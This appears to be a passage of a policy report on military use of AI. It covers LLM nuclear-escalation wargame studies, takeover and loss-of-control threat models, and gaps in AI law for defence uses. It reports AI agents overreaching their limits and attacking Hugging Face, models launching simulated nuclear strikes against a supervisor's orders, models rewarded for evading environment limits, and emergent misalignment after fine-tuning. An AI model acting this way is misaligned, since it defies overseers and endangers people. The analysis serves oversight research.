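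All five models escalated, often suddenly and in ways the researchers found hard to predict. They tended to enter arms races and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), no model de-escalated over the course of a simulation, although peaceful actions remained more common than violent ones. These models are long out of date, and Rivera and colleagues warned that their prompt wording had probably affected the results.

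In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games as the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the software replaced a player's choice with a more violent one, and only that player learned that it was an accident.

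In 95% of the games, at least one player used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield. In 76%, a player threatened a strategic strike, meaning a large attack on the enemy's homeland. Players reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and the accident rule pushed GPT-5.2 there from a lesser step the other two times. In one of those two cases, GPT-5.2 had just described its strikes as "strictly limited" to military targets. No model chose any of the eight options that involved conceding something, even when losing.

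GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so he can't attribute the whole change to time pressure.

The storylines also pushed players towards risk. One told a player that its opportunity might not come again, and Claude cited this instruction as a reason to press its advantage. The rules gave one of the two leaders a risk-tolerant character, and every game had a winner. The experiment therefore partly measured how well models play reckless leaders when a script calls for it. Payne calls the scenarios deliberately artificial.

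A much larger study found far less nuclear use. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models to recommend a course of action in 151 situations written by specialists, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers put real countries in the decision-maker's role and asked every question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. Each model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of its answers on escalation, but recommended threatening to use them in 8% to 22%.

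The two results conflict less than they seem to. A game in Payne's tournament involved about 31 choices across both players. If each choice carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, at least one player would use nuclear weapons in about 47% of games (1 − 0.98³¹). A model that looks restrained on a single question may therefore still be dangerous over a long crisis. That figure is still well below Payne's 95%, and his storylines probably explain some of the difference.

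Jensen and colleagues come from CSIS and Scale AI, which sells planning agents to the Pentagon, and Benjamin Jensen also co-wrote the CSIS report that recommended putting agents into command staffs. Their results are unfavorable to such products. A model gave the same answer all five times on only 43% of the escalation questions, and on 24% it recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some attempts but not others.

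### Comparisons with people

Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues gave people the same tests as the models, but two other studies did. *Human vs. Machine*, by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared 107 national security experts with language models in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The answers overlapped considerably, but the models could be more aggressive than the experts. Their aggressiveness depended on details such as whether the researchers had the model write out a discussion among the players before it chose.

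In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) gave six models the briefings and options that groups of American students had received in four training exercises. The models chose the same action as the students 25% to 54% of the time in the first round and 16% to 33% of the time in the second. Both the models and the students chose harsher actions as the exercises went on.

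The models mostly justified their choices in terms of stability, cooperation and reducing risk, even as their actions became more severe. A commander who judged a recommendation by its tone might therefore underestimate its severity. The study is limited because its human players were students rather than generals and because it covered few decisions (63 in the first round and 45 in the second).

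### Why the models escalate

In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Ankit Panda, a nuclear policy specialist, and Andrew Reddie, who studies wargames, attribute the models' failure to de-escalate to their training data (Panda and Reddie, 2026). They point out that the classic books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and say much less about how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war early. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and they express their doubts in private meetings that are not in the training data.

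League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, suspect that the escalation comes from the design of the games instead. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* describes games in which two AI-controlled nuclear states face a border crisis. When the players set their own aims, they found ways out of the crisis, even after the analysts gave one side extra tactical nuclear weapons. When the analysts told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, nuclear war followed. The analysts don't claim to have found the cause, because they ran each version only a few times and also let players write their own moves, whereas Payne had players choose from a menu. They propose running a few hundred games with one model, changing the objective and the menu separately.

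This experiment would be cheap and useful. Language also seems to matter. Jensen and colleagues report that *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when prompted to reason in Japanese instead of English. This is easier to explain by the training text than by the rules of a game, so both explanations may be partly right.

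### What the simulations can show about real command

Panda and Reddie argue that games between language models provide data about language models, not about people. A wargame is useful because officers bring their experience, loyalties and fears to it. Payne's tournament therefore doesn't show that real leaders would use nuclear weapons in 95% of crises.

But the criticism matters less if the purpose is to learn what a model would recommend to staff who consult it. Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. A model could still influence such a decision by summarising the intelligence or drafting the options.

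League and Dawson's result is worrying for military use. They got nuclear war by giving one side an explicit objective, as governments do with their military headquarters. Real operations usually have deadlines too, and GPT-5.2 behaved worst in the games that had them. If the structure of a game causes escalation, that is some evidence against a general tendency toward violence in the models, but an army that puts them in a similar structure would still face much the same risk.

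Military staffs may also use models to play the enemy. In Jensen and colleagues' tests, the models recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers when deciding for North Korea and in 10% when deciding for the United States. Some of the gap may reflect real differences in doctrine. But if the models exaggerate those differences, an American staff that rehearsed a crisis against a simulated North Korea would come to expect nuclear threats and might decide to strike first.

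Staff officers could reduce the problem of unstable answers by asking the model the same question several times. But repetition would not reveal a consistent bias. League and Dawson compare such a bias to a butcher's thumb on the scale, which gives the same wrong weight even if the meat is weighed a hundred times. Only a comparison with something outside the model can reveal the bias.

None of these studies tested whether experienced commanders make more violent decisions after reading a model's advice, or whether they recognise bad advice and ignore it. Researchers could test this by running a wargame in which only some officers receive a model's recommendations.

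### The argument that takeover is a distraction

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), of the AI Now Institute, argue that talk of speculative "existential" risks helps lower the standards for military AI. They start from the history of nuclear power. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, proposed limits on the risk reactors could pose to the public. He proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in daily life, and a target of 0.1 for engineers to aim for. Engineers would estimate the danger, but elected officials and regulators would decide how much was acceptable.

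Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and safety organisations justify rapid adoption by pointing to a race with China and to catastrophes that nobody can measure. They say these groups have also loosened the meaning of terms such as "safety case", which in engineering means a documented argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. As a result, they argue, a language model may be used in a targeting system without meeting a standard that engineers would demand of a reactor. Khlaaf and Myers West also reject the defence that AI makes fewer errors than an average person, because its failures are different and harder to predict.

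Events in 2026 support part of this argument. Hegseth did not quantify the risk that his January strategy accepted, and Anthropic, which often warns of catastrophe, allowed offensive cyber operations. Fear of dangerous AI in an enemy's hands can lead a laboratory to arm its own government first.

There is less evidence for the other half of the charge. The officials who hurried military AI in 2026 mostly cited China and speed, and paid little attention to arguments for or against takeover risk. Amodei objected to lethal autonomous weapons on grounds of reliability, which is a worry about accidents. Nobody has shown that concern about takeover drew people or money away from the Pentagon's AI oversight office. In these cases, people worried about takeover and people worried about accidents wanted many of the same restrictions.

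Khlaaf and Myers West are right that the narrower harms rest on better evidence, but the three kinds of harm also differ in how bad they could be and whether anyone could recover from them:

| Harm | Evidence | Severity | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | Strong: real deaths and official investigations | Usually a few deaths to hundreds, more if many units share a fault | The dead stay dead, but the harm stops when the owner stops the system |
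| Escalation | Real false alarms and crises, but the evidence on language models comes from simulations | Up to a nuclear war that kills hundreds of millions of people or more | Leaders can end a small war, though not by switching off the software; recovery from a nuclear war could take generations |
| Takeover | No case; some of the ingredients have appeared in tests and in the July 2026 incidents | All of humanity loses power, and everyone may die | None, since people could not regain control |

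Investigators can count accidents. In 2003, Patriot missiles shot down one friendly aircraft for about every 20,000 coalition sorties. An army can decide whether that rate is acceptable and measure whether a repair lowers it. Starr's method works for risks like this, but it fails for takeover, which has no past cases to count, and works poorly for nuclear war, where the record consists of near misses.

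A planner who considered only risks that can be counted would fix the Patriot missile system but ignore the kind of false alarm Petrov faced. The risk of escalation is reason enough to be careful with general models in a nuclear crisis, whatever one thinks of takeover. Elsewhere, the three concerns lead to different priorities. Someone worried mainly about accidents would want testing and better-trained operators, someone worried about escalation would want more time for leaders to decide, and someone worried about takeover would also want limits on access and changes to how laboratories train models.

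### Where the risks meet

These harms can share a cause. A misaligned agent would need its supervisors to trust it as readily as the Patriot crews trusted their software. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. According to CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, it erodes a user's ability to meaningfully control an AI system.

Reducing accidents can make this worse. Suppose engineers improve a planning agent until only one recommendation in 10,000 is seriously wrong. Officers will then see almost nothing but good advice, and their ability to spot bad advice will fade, as the Patriot crews' skills did. That may be acceptable if the remaining errors are random. It is much worse if the agent behaves well in ordinary work but misbehaves in rare situations, as OpenAI's agents did when given impossible tasks.

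War might weaken control further. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) describes three ways this could happen. The paper focuses on wars that aren't between great powers, such as civil and proxy wars, because researchers have mostly neglected them. Little about the three mechanisms is specific to small wars, though, and great powers are likely to have the most capable systems.

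**Hurried deployment.** The pressure to delegate may also lead a government to cut tests short and choose an agent that asks for fewer approvals over a better-behaved one. Kempkey and colleagues think the effect depends on how much performance an army must give up for safety, and on whether that loss outweighs its preference for reliable systems. Haste would do less damage if a safe agent fought just as well.

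In a long war, AI systems may gain wider access by taking over intelligence, supply and administrative work from officials who die, flee or go to the front. An agent that distributes food and fuel in a besieged city would need to know where everyone lives, and people would have to do what it says, even if the government never connected it to a weapon. The danger would be much smaller if the agents helped officials without replacing them.

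**Weaker detection.** Kempkey and colleagues divide this problem into observing a failure, finding its cause and intervening. All three are harder under attack. In peacetime, OpenAI did not connect its agents' attack on Hugging Face to its own test until a week after the attack ended. Officers at a headquarters under constant cyberattack might assume that any strange activity on their networks came from the enemy. Even if they suspected their own agent, they might hesitate to shut it down while it was helping to direct air defence, just as the Army kept its Patriots running. Better monitoring software and satellite images could help investigators, so war may not always weaken detection.

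Kempkey and colleagues call this the most speculative part of their work and give no probabilities for it. They also stress that the paths matter only if the parties to these wars can obtain highly capable AI. A simple model with invented numbers shows why the size of the effect is so uncertain:

P(loss of control) = P(a misaligned system is in use) × P(it has enough access) × P(nobody stops it in time)

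Suppose that in peacetime these are 1%, 10% and 10%, for a combined chance of one in 10,000. If war doubled each, the combined chance would be eight in 10,000, so small increases at every step can multiply into a large one. But if laboratories learned to train models that never pursued unintended goals, the first factor would be zero and war would add nothing to this kind of risk. The factors may also depend on one another, since the same emergency that hurries deployment also distracts the people who might notice a fault.

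A loss of control can also cause a war. OpenAI's agents attacked a company in July. If they had attacked a foreign defence ministry, the ministry might have taken it for a deliberate American operation and responded before OpenAI knew what had happened. Even if the American government truthfully said the agents had acted without orders, it would be hard to tell that it wasn't lying. In Payne's games, too, the opponent could see an accidental escalation but could not tell that it was accidental.

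*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment on 12 models, including Claude 3.5 and OpenAI's o1, in which models launched simulated nuclear strikes in defiance of a supervisor's commands. Better reasoning did not eliminate this behavior. The scenarios were invented, so the experiment is weak evidence of how models would behave in a real headquarters, but it does show that the same act can be both an escalation and a failure of control.

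A ceasefire might not restore control. By then, the clerks who ran the supply system may have other jobs or be dead, and nobody else might know how to do their work. If the government took away the agents' permissions, it would have to accept shortages while it trained new people, at a time when the country was least able to withstand shortages.

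## What the military exemption leaves unregulated

Civilian AI laws require large laboratories to look for some of the faults that could lead to a loss of control. When an armed force buys a model, most of those duties stop applying at some point between development and military use. That point depends on a few clauses defining each law's scope, which differ considerably between jurisdictions.

### What each law excludes

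The European Union's AI Act has the broadest exemption. Article 2(3) leaves out AI systems that people sell or use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". This applies to modified and unmodified systems, and to private contractors as well as armies. Recital 24, a part of the preamble that helps courts interpret the article, covers mixed cases. A company that sells one system for both war and civilian work has to comply with the Act, but an army that uses a civilian system for war does not. If the police later start using a military system, they have to make it comply. The recital justifies the exemption partly because public international law is a more suitable framework for regulating lethal force.

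The exemption refers to AI systems, but the Act regulates general-purpose models separately. A model is the trained core, which becomes a system when somebody adds parts such as a user interface. A laboratory that sells a model in Europe therefore keeps its duties for that model even if a defence ministry is a customer. The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Their makers must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The preamble lists "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among the systemic risks.

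The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI, human rights and democracy for signature in 2024, and the United States was among the first to sign. Article 3 excludes national defence entirely. Governments also don't have to apply the convention when protecting their national security, but they must still respect international law and their own democratic institutions. The convention therefore places only a weak condition on an intelligence agency that uses a model to read foreign emails, and no duties on an army that uses the same model to plan a bombing campaign.

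California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, does not exempt the armed forces by name, but its definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the federal government", and the Act does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. It covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and most of its duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish how they manage catastrophic risk, report publicly on each new or substantially modified model, and tell the state's emergency services office about critical safety incidents within 15 days. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident, and its possible causes include a model evading the control of its developer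 or user.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators amended it in early 2026 to follow California's law closely, and it apparently has the same exclusion for federal activity, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. China's rules on generative AI, in force since 2023, cover only services that companies offer to the public, so they also exclude a model that the PLA keeps for its own use.

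### From the laboratory to the battlefield

Suppose a large Californian laboratory trains a frontier model, sells it to the public in the United States and Europe, and then sells it to an American military command. While the laboratory trains the model and sells it to civilians, it has all the duties that the EU and California impose. Misalignment is the harm most likely to start at this stage, as when OpenAI's training rewarded models for getting around the limits of their environment.

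California's law also covers models that a laboratory uses only internally. Large developers must regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks they see in such use. This matters because the main model in the Hugging Face attack was an unreleased prototype. But the laws mostly require companies to write a safety plan, follow it and report what goes wrong. They do not set a level of misalignment at which a laboratory must stop. The EU Act also requires companies to reduce the risk, but leaves much of the judgment about how far to them. A laboratory could obey all these rules and still sell a model with a fault that nobody had found.

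Next, the laboratory alters the model for the command, perhaps to make it refuse less, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov. The EU Act doesn't apply to a system sold only for defence. California's law goes further by requiring a new public report on a substantially modified model, but the laboratory may redact parts of it to protect national security. A contract that forbade the laboratory to discuss the military version would also override the reporting requirement, so the Department of Defense could create much of its own exemption through its contracts.

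If the command modifies the model, even the equivalent civilian rules would hardly apply. Under the European Commission's guidelines, whoever modifies a model becomes its provider only if the extra training takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Training a frontier model further on classified reports would take far less.

Altering a model can make it misaligned as well as less likely to refuse a bad order. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not tell the user. The altered model then gave misaligned answers to about 20% of selected questions unrelated to code, such as that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers. The effect disappeared when the examples included a legitimate reason for the flawed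 code, such as a computer security class. A military command that trained a model to write attack code, and stated that purpose in the examples, might therefore avoid the problem, but no AI law requires it to check.

Civilian AI law no longer applies once the command builds agents around the model. The state laws don't cover a unit that writes a harness, because it has not trained a frontier model, and the European exemption would apply to a European army doing the same. The most likely harm at this stage is that agents overreach, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face. None of these laws would require a command to report such an incident to anyone.

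Congress has begun to fill this part of the gap. The defence act for fiscal 2026 ordered the Department to write a standard framework for assessing its AI models by June 2027 and to assess its major systems by January 2028. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, note that a "major" system must have at least 500 users a year and that the definition excludes systems still in research or testing. They worry that the most powerful systems may have only a few users. The programmes described earlier support this concern. GenAI.mil, with millions of users, qualifies easily. ECHOTRIBBLE would not qualify as long as it is a prototype, and it might never have 500 users. Task Force Lexington's agents might qualify, depending on whether the Department counts the people they work for as users.

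Finally, the command connects the agents to weapons or networks. The law of war applies in full here, as does Directive 3000.09 if the result is an autonomous weapon. The most likely harms are accidents and, in a crisis, escalation. On the first day of the war with Iran, a missile strike on a school near a military base killed 175 people, most of them girls. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports speculation that Claude was involved, but also cites the technology scholar Kevin Baker, who blamed Maven and the officials behind it much more than Claude. He argued that Maven had relied on old information, since the school had stopped being part of an Iranian military compound by 2016.

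The law of war requires attackers to do everything feasible to check that a target is military, so it already covers a mistake like the one Baker describes. It is much less relevant to takeover because it governs attacks. A planning agent with permanent access to a command network might never attack anyone, and no treaty limits that access.

### If the state trains the model

If the Department of Defense trained its own frontier model, no civilian AI law would cover any stage of the work. California could not impose its rules on the Department, because the US Constitution prevents states from regulating the federal government. A European defence ministry that trained a model for its own forces would not be selling it, so rules on AI sales would not apply, and the Council of Europe's convention excludes defence.

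The difference is greatest for misalignment. A private laboratory usually sells roughly the same model to civilians and soldiers, so the civilian rules also protect the soldiers to some extent. If a test for European regulators showed that a model deceived its operators, the Pentagon could learn of it before connecting the model to other systems. A state's own model would have no civilian version for outsiders to test, so its users would have to rely on the officials who trained it to report such problems.

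If laboratories keep building the models, the rules on training cover the general ability that takeover arguments are about, and the exemption leaves alteration, access and use unregulated; if the state builds them, training is unregulated too. Two cases are less clear. A laboratory could train a model only for the military, and the EU Act would then probably never apply because nobody would put the model on the European market. The government could also use the Defense Production Act to make a laboratory train a model. The laboratory would still be the developer under California's law, but federal law would override any state rule that interfered with the order.

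Congress has done little to prepare rules for a state-built model. The AI Futures Steering Committee must write policy on systems approaching AGI, but Basumallik and colleagues note that Congress gave it no staff or budget of its own and requires it to meet only once a quarter. As of 30 June, no public document showed that the Department had set it up by the April deadline. The committee will continue until the end of 2027, but it has no specific tasks for the eleven months after its report is due.

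The administration's budget request for fiscal 2027 includes $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. That could in principle pay for many of the largest training runs. The Department may only want the computers to run models it buys, as the June 2026 memorandum's order for high-security computing facilities suggests. The money also depends on the special budget procedure that seemed to have stalled by December. But if Congress did pay for the computers, it would remove one of the largest and most visible obstacles to a government training programme.

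### What partly fills the gap

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on AI, which is voluntary and which no court can enforce. The Associated Press reports in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president presented the administration's approach as working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

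An outside auditor could find faults that a company's own safety plan misses. But the accord's promises are made by companies, so it mostly covers training, which civilian law already regulates, and does not bind a military command that alters a model or builds agents with it. Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and Reflection, which also have agreements for the Department's classified networks, are not among the accord's six signatories.

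Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand proposed a bill in October that would impose legal duties on suppliers. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, reports that it would cover companies that have AI deals worth $100 million or more with the Department and meet other conditions. They would have to describe their security practices, list who has access to their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and disclose past cases in which a model evaded safeguards or acted autonomously without a prompt. They would also have to report the theft of weights and similar incidents within 72 hours, and worrying behaviour by a model within seven days of discovering that it was material. At least every 90 days, they would have to certify that their information was still accurate.

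Such a law would have required OpenAI to tell the Department about an incident like the one at Hugging Face, provided its contracts were large enough. The deadlines would have started only when OpenAI understood what its agents had done, a week after the attack ended. A larger weakness is that companies can report only what they see, and they may see nothing on a classified network. A military command that adapted a freely available model might have no supplier to report incidents.

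The October bill may not need to pass by itself. The Senate's annual defence bill for fiscal 2027 has a section with a similar title on insider threats at large AI contractors, according to the contents page in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026). The defence bill also has one section on using AI agents "at scale and speed" and another on security standards for the Department's agents.

The defence bill would add the most regulation at the stage when commands connect AI to weapons. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the requirements that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene, shut it down and take manual control. The system would have to give them adequate monitoring data and record how it selected targets. The bill would also put the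 reviews in Directive 3000.09 into law and forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. At the same time, the committee urged the Department to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI.

The bill's new repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses may be its most useful part for concerns about loss of control. It would presumably include cases where an agent ignored its limits without hurting anyone. OpenAI's staff saw several such signs before July but did not connect them. A central record would give the Department a better chance of connecting similar signs.

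The Senate's text seems weaker than O'Shaughnessy and Oyer claim. They write that it would block the removal of people from the kill chain, and so effectively override the update of Directive 3000.09 that the June memorandum ordered. But the text keeps the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", which a person on the loop who can stop a weapon appears to satisfy. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the text also doesn't address the waiver for urgent military need, so it is unclear whether the Department could still skip the reviews. Earlier defence acts at least require the Department to tell Congress about each waiver within 30 days and to brief it within 30 days of changing the directive.

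Senator Adam Schiff's separate bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), is stricter. With some exceptions, it would require senior review of weapons that use AI to recommend targets, even if a person chooses among those targets. The directive currently exempts such weapons. A weapon would need a person's authorisation to extend its targets, area or time limits. If it lost contact, it could attack only targets an operator had already selected. A jammed drone could therefore finish the last 500 metres of its flight to a chosen vehicle, but could not look for another one. Like the committee's text, the bill mainly regulates weapons, so it would probably not cover a planning agent that is not part of a weapon.

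The House's milder defence bill would give the Department a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons and require procedures to identify the commanders responsible for authorising, supervising and ending the use of force.

Neither version was law in early December. The House committee approved its bill by 44 votes to 12 and the Senate committee by 18 to 9, according to MeriTalk. LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) records that a motion to take up the Senate bill failed on 14 July, with 50 votes to 46 when it needed 60. In November, negotiators were working on a joint text, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than sixty years, so some version will probably pass. But Democrats will take control of both chambers in January, and Legal 500's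 *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) calls the bill's future uncertain. If the current Congress does not finish by then, the next one will have to start again. That would delay the rules on human judgment but might not weaken them, because they came largely from a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons.

Basumallik and colleagues warn that the final text could also include another attempt to override state AI laws. Lawmakers dropped a similar provision from last year's bill shortly before it passed. If Congress overrode California's and New York's laws without replacing them, American law would have few rules on how laboratories train general models, and the gap would extend to the first stage even when private companies build the models.

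Any of these rules would also need people to apply them. The Department's responsible-AI office is the natural place for much of this work, but it had filled three of its ten posts when GAO examined it. GAO recommended that the Department address the shortage and give the office's working council a formal charter. Military Times reports that officials told the auditors the council had stopped meeting because of other priorities, including writing guidance on generative AI. The Senate's defence bill would have the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation check that autonomous weapons work against enemies who adapt. But the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association.
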